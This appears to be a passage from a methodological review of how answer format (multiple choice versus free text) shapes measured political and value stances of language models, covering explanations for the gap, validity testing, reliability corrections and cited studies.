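The gap may arise because a model that answers with only an option label can't write out arguments that could change its answer. If so, a model that writes its reasons before picking an option should give answers close to its free-text ones.

Researchers can test whether writing reasons changes a model's answer by using three versions of the question: a label alone, reasons followed by a label, and free text. If disagreement rises from 40% with a label alone to 60% with reasons first and 70% in free text, writing reasons could account for 20 of the 30 percentage points. A fourth version, with the label first and the reasons afterwards, would test whether the request for reasons itself has an effect, since reasons written after a choice can't affect it.

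The evidence so far suggests that reasoning matters mostly in close cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five recent models with and without their reasoning modes on 100 moral scenarios. Overall agreement between the models was about the same in both modes. On 21 disputed scenarios, reasoning raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. If these scenarios were chosen because the models disagreed without reasoning, some of this rise would be expected by chance. Reasoning changed the models' verdicts less often than it changed the ethical theory they named.

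Asking for reasons can also reduce the other biases, which makes a successful test harder to interpret. In Huang's experiment, reasoning moved the apparent bias of Sonnet 4.5 from −0.91 to about −0.21 and cut Luna's lean toward affirmative answers from 0.42 to 0.22. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but not that of the answer word. If asking for reasons closes the gap, researchers should rerun the negation and order checks with reasons included, because the reasons may have removed a bias in the fixed answers without changing how the model weighs the arguments.

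Turning on a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee that the model reasons. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's trials. Madur found average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. A visible paragraph of reasons is easier to check and closer to what the model does in an essay.

### Training

Developers train models to follow format instructions and to write helpful prose, which on political topics often means balanced prose. A model could therefore learn to pick an option when it sees a list and to present both sides when it doesn't. If so, the gap should grow during training, as multiple-choice answers become more decisive and open-ended answers more balanced.

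Testing whether training affects the gap requires versions of one model from before and after each stage of training. The base model needs prompts such as the opening line of a blog post instead of an instruction. Researchers should also report how many usable answers each version gives. If the base model rarely picks a listed option, a change in the gap may only reflect which answers researchers could count.

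Several papers, including Schwager and colleagues and the gender-bias study, suggest that training teaches models different habits for different formats, but there is little direct evidence for this. Those two studies tested only models that had already been through instruction training. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also say that finding the cause would require comparing versions from successive training stages. The frequent refusals in the abortion pilot fit the explanation, but it's impossible to tell whether training caused them without testing an earlier version of the same model.

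Some findings count against this explanation. It predicts that trained models would be less consistent between short choices and long answers than their base versions, but in Nair and Wang's value-profile comparison they were somewhat more consistent. The response biases that Meyer and colleagues measured ran in both directions, which doesn't look like the effect of a common habit learned in training, though they tested no base models. An earlier study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), found that no model reproduced all the known human response biases, but all reacted to changes unrelated to those biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* notes that in the 2023 study, training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to the unrelated ones. Training may therefore reduce some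 format effects and increase others.

Researchers could also try to create the gap through training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on texts in which GPT-5.4 gave 60 to 120 words of reasoning for an assigned survey answer. In a similar experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model on bare survey choices and another on the same choices with reasons, then ask both for essays on the same questions. If the first copy changed only its multiple-choice answers while the second also changed its essays, that would show that training can create a gap between formats, but not that ordinary training did so in existing models.

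### Predictions, checks and evidence

| Explanation | Prediction | Check | Current evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing bias | Agreement with a proposition and its negation adds up to more than 100% in multiple choice but not in free text | Negate every proposition in both formats | Fits the one-way flips, but no paired test with negations. The direction of response bias varies between models. |
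| No neutral option | Answers move from a side to "neither", and the gap shrinks when neutrality is allowed | Add a neutral answer to both formats, and a separate option to decline | Strong for models that often choose neutral answers. Can't explain GPT-3.5's flips alone. |
| Option order and labels | The gap changes with the list while the free text stays the same | Reverse the order, change the labels, and combine both with negations | Strong evidence of the effects, including in recent models. Their share of the gap is unknown. |
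| Genre and task | Stances differ between kinds of free text, and a plain answer is closer to multiple choice | Vary the genre with the same forcing instruction | Indirect. Huang found a close match when the task stayed the same, while effects in *Framing the Narrative* differed most where it changed. |
| Reasons before the answer | Reasons followed by a label give results close to free text | Compare a label alone, reasons then a label, and free text | Mixed. Verdicts change mainly in close cases, and reasoning also reduces some response biases. |
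| Training | The gap grows from the base model to the trained one | Test versions of one model from each stage in both formats | Weak. Most studies cover only trained models, and one comparison with base models points the other way. |

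## Which format better predicts what the model writes elsewhere

To help decide which format to trust, researchers can test how well the answers in each format predict what the model writes in other tasks. Even a complete explanation of why the answers differ between formats would not show which format to trust.

Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner lake, because they have no true value to check the answers against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the economists' standards to language models. Comparing formats tests one of these standards, *convergent validity*, which is whether two measures of the same thing agree. Another standard, *criterion validity*, is whether a measure matches something outside itself. Doing well on one kind of test doesn't guarantee doing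 well on another. Alexander and Kling gave an economic survey to six models, and the two newest passed every test of economic theory that could be scored but differed on convergent validity.

### The three parts of the test

Researchers first measure the model's stance on each proposition in both formats, using matched prompts. They then collect *criterion text*, the model's other writing on the same issues. For a proposition about taxing the rich, the model might draft a letter to a newspaper about the budget, outline a lesson on tax policy, or advise a user whose city has to choose between a higher top tax rate and shorter library hours. The prompts for these texts should raise the issue without quoting the proposition or asking for an opinion. Finally, a coder who hasn't seen the model's earlier answers assigns a stance to each text, and the researchers check which format better predicted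 those stances.

The coder has to work blind because many texts are borderline. A coder who knows the model chose "disagree" can easily read a lukewarm paragraph as disagreement.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what "better" means, because reasonable definitions can favor different formats. The table shows an invented example.

| Share agreeing | Multiple choice | Free text | Criterion text |
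| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition A | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Proposition B | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| Proposition C | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Proposition D | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Correlation with criterion text | 1.00 | 0.93 | – |
| Average error | 30 points | 10 points | – |
| Majority stance correct | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | – |

Multiple-choice answers correlate perfectly with the criterion text, but they overstate agreement by 30 points on every proposition and get the majority stance wrong on two. A constant bias toward agreeing would produce this pattern. Researchers who want to know which side a model takes therefore need to check the errors and majorities as well as the correlation. If researchers can use negated propositions to measure the bias, they can subtract it and test the multiple-choice forecast again.

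A study with few propositions can detect only large differences between the two formats. With 62 propositions, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.67. Both formats use the same propositions, so resampling the propositions many times and calculating the difference between the two correlations each time is more informative than comparing two separate intervals.

No published study seems to have all three parts. Chetvergov and colleagues come closest, since they put the same situations to models as ratings, choices and free answers. But their own-answer test reused the free answers, so it didn't provide separate criterion text. The success rate quoted earlier for predicting choices from ratings, about 73%, fell to about 62% on the longer social situations. Those predictions were from one fixed format to another on the same situations, so predictions of essays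 on a new task could well be less accurate.

### Free text as a predictor of free text

Free text has a built-in advantage if the criterion text consists of essays. Suppose a model's answers combine a stance that carries over to everything it produces with a habit specific to the format, which raises agreement on some propositions and lowers it on others. Across propositions, the stance has a variance of 1, and each format's habit has a variance of 0.5. The habits are unrelated to the stance and to one another. Ignoring random noise, the correlations are:

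| Criterion | Multiple choice | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essays with the same prose habit | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.00 |
| Decisions with a habit of their own | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 |

The two formats measure the shared stance equally well, but a researcher who tested them only against essays would conclude that free text is far better.

The resemblance between a free-text measurement and the writing it predicts is only a problem for broad claims. Someone who wants to predict a model's opinion pieces should measure its opinion pieces, since the habits of that format are part of what needs predicting. Someone who wants to know which side the model favors across many uses needs criterion tasks that resemble the free-text measurement to different degrees, which could include a blog post, advice, and a task with hardly any prose, such as dividing a budget between programs.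 If the advantage of free text disappears as the tasks become less like essays, the resemblance probably caused it.

Having one coder label both the free-text answers and the criterion text can create a similar advantage. If that coder consistently misreads a proposition that contains a negation, the two sets of labels will agree because they share the same mistake. A different coder should therefore label the criterion text.

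### Correcting for unreliable measures

As with value profiles, noise lowers the correlation between a format and the criterion. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities of the measure and the criterion are 0.5 and 0.6, researchers will observe

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(0.5 × 0.6) recovers the 0.8. This correction can change which format looks better:

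| | True correlation | Reliability of the measure | Reliability of the criterion | Observed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Free text | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

Here free text is the better measure, but it looks worse because the researchers collected too little of it. A standard formula for repeated measurements says that multiplying their number by *k* changes a reliability of *R* to

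*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

With four times as many free-text answers, the reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation would rise from 0.44 to 0.55, higher than the correlation for multiple choice.

Researchers should report both the observed and the corrected correlations. The observed correlation shows how well the measurement predicts as it stands, and the corrected one estimates how well it could predict with unlimited repeats. An unreliable criterion lowers both formats' correlations by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which format has the higher one. Each format's own reliability does affect this, and researchers have to estimate it from different templates. If all the repeats use one template, the answers will look too reliable and the correction will be too small.

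Repeats also can't reveal a coder's consistent mistakes. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people who coded whether texts endorsed or discouraged certain values agreed with a kappa of about 0.81. The model coder matched human labels less closely, with a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples. Coding errors affect the free-text measure and the criterion text but not the multiple-choice answers.

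*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with behavior in open-ended chats, and reports reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62 for the chat ratings. With reliabilities that low, even a perfect questionnaire would have an observed correlation with the ratings of at most 0.56 to 0.79. Correcting for the low reliability is risky, because an error in the reliability estimate also distorts the corrected correlation. For example, if a perfectly reliable questionnaire has an observed correlation of 0.2 with the ratings, the correction raises it to 0.36 if the ratings' reliability is 0.31, but to 0.45 if it is really 0.2. The ratings covered only 20 prompts, so collecting text from more tasks would probably help more than refining the correction.

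### Survey answers, preferred actions and likely replies

Two studies test whether multiple-choice answers predict something closer to behavior. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) used 206 World Values Survey questions and measured the model's answers in three ways. They read the probability of each option's label, calculated the probability of each complete option, or had the model reply ten times and counted the labels it chose.

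GPT-4-turbo wrote the situations for the criterion. In one situation, written for the question of how important family is, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents. The two possible actions are to agree and prepare a room, or to look for an assisted living facility nearby. The model being tested rated each action separately, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the probability it had given to the matching end of the survey scale.

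Across nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. (Shen and colleagues had reported 0.1 to 0.3 in their preprint.) Some smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one. Generated replies did best for some models, including two versions of Qwen 2.5 with correlations around 0.4, but no method was consistently best.

This is good evidence that reading multiple-choice answers differently doesn't make them strong predictors. It is only weak evidence about free text, because the model still had to choose from the listed options when it generated replies, and the outcome being predicted was a rating rather than a piece of writing. The correlations may be weak partly because of the situations used, since a model that considers family very important could reasonably recommend assisted living. Noise also contributed. When Shen and colleagues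 made the answers less sensitive to the prompt, the correlations rose but remained weak.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* has a criterion closer to ordinary use. It is the probability that each of eight open models gave to five prewritten replies to each social situation in ValuePortrait. The correlations quoted earlier were weak on average, at 0.31 and 0.28, but they ranged from −0.11 for GPT-OSS 20B on the shorter questionnaire to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B on the longer one. The two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.74 on average.

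Unreliable measurement could explain much of the difference. On the longer questionnaire, grouping items by the value they were meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% for random groupings. For the reply probabilities, both figures were about 4%, so a profile averaged from these scores may contain little signal. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74 and the reply profile has a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.31. But a true correlation of 0.43 would also appear as 0.31 if the reply profile's reliability were 0.7.

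The two models whose reply probabilities showed the most structure, Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B, also had the highest correlations with the longer questionnaire. That fits the unreliability explanation, although the model with the third most structure had a correlation of −0.08. Human ratings of the same replies did show some structure, so the replies are not entirely meaningless as a test of values.

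Part of the problem may be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. The researchers rewrote the items to hide this, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking when others have nothing left to say. Average agreement between questionnaires and reply probabilities then increased. So a fixed-option question might better predict what the model writes elsewhere if it described a concrete situation instead of naming the value.

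In the same study, models played people of different ages, sexes, education levels and political views. Their answers to the longer questionnaire shifted in roughly the same directions as those of the corresponding human groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the reply probabilities, the similarity was −0.03. A persona that works in a questionnaire may therefore have a very different effect on what the model writes.

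The study can't show which format predicts better because it has no free-text measure to compare with the questionnaire. A model also might never write any of the five prewritten replies, though the researchers did check that the replies were plausible. When they added ten of the model's own replies to each set of five, the most probable prewritten reply typically ranked fourth out of 15.

### Writing tasks as a criterion

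The Swedish election study by Bruinsma and colleagues includes the varied writing that the other two studies lack. Its 77 tasks include policy briefs, press releases, speeches and social media captions. It has no multiple-choice answers, so it can't show which format predicts better, but its tasks are examples of the writing researchers would have to predict.

One problem is that a model's stance varies a lot between tasks. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 12 supportive texts, 25 neutral ones and 37 opposed ones, and refused three times. Its average stance was slightly opposed, but any single task would have been a poor guide to the others. Across the six models, one category covered at least half the tasks on only 46% to 79% of the propositions. GPT had the highest figure, mainly because its texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions. Neither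 format can predict GPT's side well on those propositions, because most of its texts don't take one.

The neutral prompts are also slanted. One is for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favor. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposition, even though the list includes leaving the EU and leaving NATO. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which Bruinsma and colleagues describe as pointing in opposite directions. *Templated or fully synthetic?* identifies a similar problem in studies of this kind, where the words needed to fit an issue into a template are rarely neutral and can shift the results.

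Using text that leans toward agreement as the criterion would favor whichever format also leans that way, which for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B was multiple choice. Asking for an essay on whether Sweden should adopt the euro would be fairer. Prompts that openly request one side are even less suitable, because the models usually comply. They wrote supportive text for 83% to 93% of positive requests and opposing text for 97% to 99% of negative ones.

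The study also suggests a demanding baseline for any forecast of a model's writing, which is how well other models' writing predicts it. The models' average positions across the 107 propositions correlated strongly with one another, averaging 0.77 to 0.82 for every model except Grok, which averaged 0.63. Some of this similarity probably comes from the slanted prompts. But if a model's writing correlates at 0.6 with its own multiple-choice answers and at 0.8 with another model's writing, the multiple-choice answers give researchers little information about that particular model.

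Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the stances, and its coding still needs checking. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 responses for two human coders but hadn't finished that validation.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models' average stances with party positions from Swedish voting guides, where the possible scores are −2, −1, +1 and +2. A model that writes only balanced text scores zero on every question, so its distance from a party is 1 for each mild position and 2 for each strong one. It will therefore appear closest to the party with the most mild positions, whatever their direction. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who compare free text with fixed human answers should at least check which answers a completely neutral model would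 appear closest to.

### When the questions change as well

Answers to a value question may predict poorly for reasons unrelated to their format. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire called Smartvote, then had nine leading models vote on 48 real referenda. One of the nine refused almost every time in the main version of the test, so the comparison covered eight.

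On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. The correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referenda, the correlation averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't significantly predict the direction of its votes (correlation = −0.25, *p* = 0.55).

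Both tests used fixed options, with four answers on the questionnaire and yes or no on the referenda. The study therefore shows that multiple-choice answers to one set of political questions can fail to predict multiple-choice answers to another. If Barmettler had collected essays about the referenda and found the same result, readers might have mistakenly blamed the answer options.

The correlation of −0.25 comes from only eight models, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The models' positions on the questionnaire were also close together, which leaves little variation to predict from. Comparing many issues within each model, using questions on the same policies in both tests, would be more informative than comparing the overall positions of a few models.

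A tendency to vote no probably explains some of the shift. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referenda and Mistral on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less even if its politics haven't moved to the right. As with a bias toward agreeing, reversing the proposals would help separate this tendency from a political stance.

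Real decisions have another weakness as a criterion because a model may have memorized their outcomes. GPT-5.4's votes matched the results of 47 of the 48 referenda. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for referenda held after the models' release, but few were recent enough to test this. Essays and advice avoid this problem unless the model reproduces a published position.

### The case for fixed options

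Besides predicting essays, a measure has to be practical to score. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, make a good case for multiple choice for questions where no answer is correct. They gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, in 9,514 versions with five runs each. Scoring the roughly 380,000 responses by hand would have been impractical, but a program could read nearly all the answers, leaving fewer than 1% for manual review.

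Fixed options also let the researchers change one thing at a time. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when North Korea was the acting state and in about 10% when the United States was. With free-text answers, a coder might read the same paragraph as more threatening when it mentions North Korea, and this error would be hard to separate from the models' behavior.

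The third advantage is that other researchers can repeat the count without the original coder, which may be a model that its developer has since withdrawn. The answers may still vary between runs, but the variation is easy to see. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. The option order was random in every run, so some of the disagreement may be due to order.

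Some decisions also involve choosing from a list. Jensen and colleagues point out that military planners prepare several courses of action for decision-makers to compare. A multiple-choice question is close to the actual task of a model that will choose between such plans.

To check whether their lists left out important answers, Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with a "None of the above" option and asked what the model would recommend instead. Models chose that option in 40 of 136 responses, including 12 of 64 on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. The only listed choices on arms control were to cooperate or not, and in all 14 responses the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

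Two experts then matched each alternative to the closest listed option without knowing the model's earlier answers. For 28 of the 40, at least one expert picked the option the model had chosen most often in the main runs, but both did so for only 20. When the model still chose a listed option, the choice matched its usual answer 77% of the time. Jensen and colleagues take this as support for their lists. The results are fairly reassuring on escalation, but the arms-control list needs another option, because models passed over the listed options in more than half of the responses. A plain rerun of the same prompts would also be useful for telling how many of the mismatches came from the new option and how many from ordinary variation.

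The check takes little work, and researchers could use it in value surveys too. It tests only whether the list is adequate, so it can't replace a test against the model's other writing.

Repeatability alone can also be misleading. Shen and colleagues describe a scoring method that would be perfectly stable but uninformative, because it gives every option the same probability whatever the question. Another reason to use fixed options is to compare models with people, but the result depends on the measure used. Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common measures of how far a model's survey answers are from human ones.

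### Matching the format to the claim

The choice of format should depend on what researchers want to say about the model.

| Claim | Format | Important check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model picks a certain plan from a list | Multiple choice, with the list it will see in use | Reorder the options and offer "None of the above" |
| The model's answers resemble those of people in a survey | The survey's own question and options | Use more than one measure of similarity |
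| A persona or a change of wording affects the model's answers | Multiple choice for all conditions, free text for a sample | See whether the effect also appears in the free text |
| The model takes a certain side in opinion pieces | Opinion pieces | Have people label a sample |
| The model stays balanced when users raise an issue | Free text without a forcing instruction | Name the issue in the prompt without suggesting a side |
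| The model favors a certain side across many uses | Both formats and separate criterion text | Include tasks that don't resemble essays |

Only the last claim needs the full three-part test, which needn't be large. Sixty propositions, each with ten multiple-choice answers, ten free-text answers and 20 criterion texts, would take 2,400 responses per model. Bruinsma and colleagues requested more than ten times as many.
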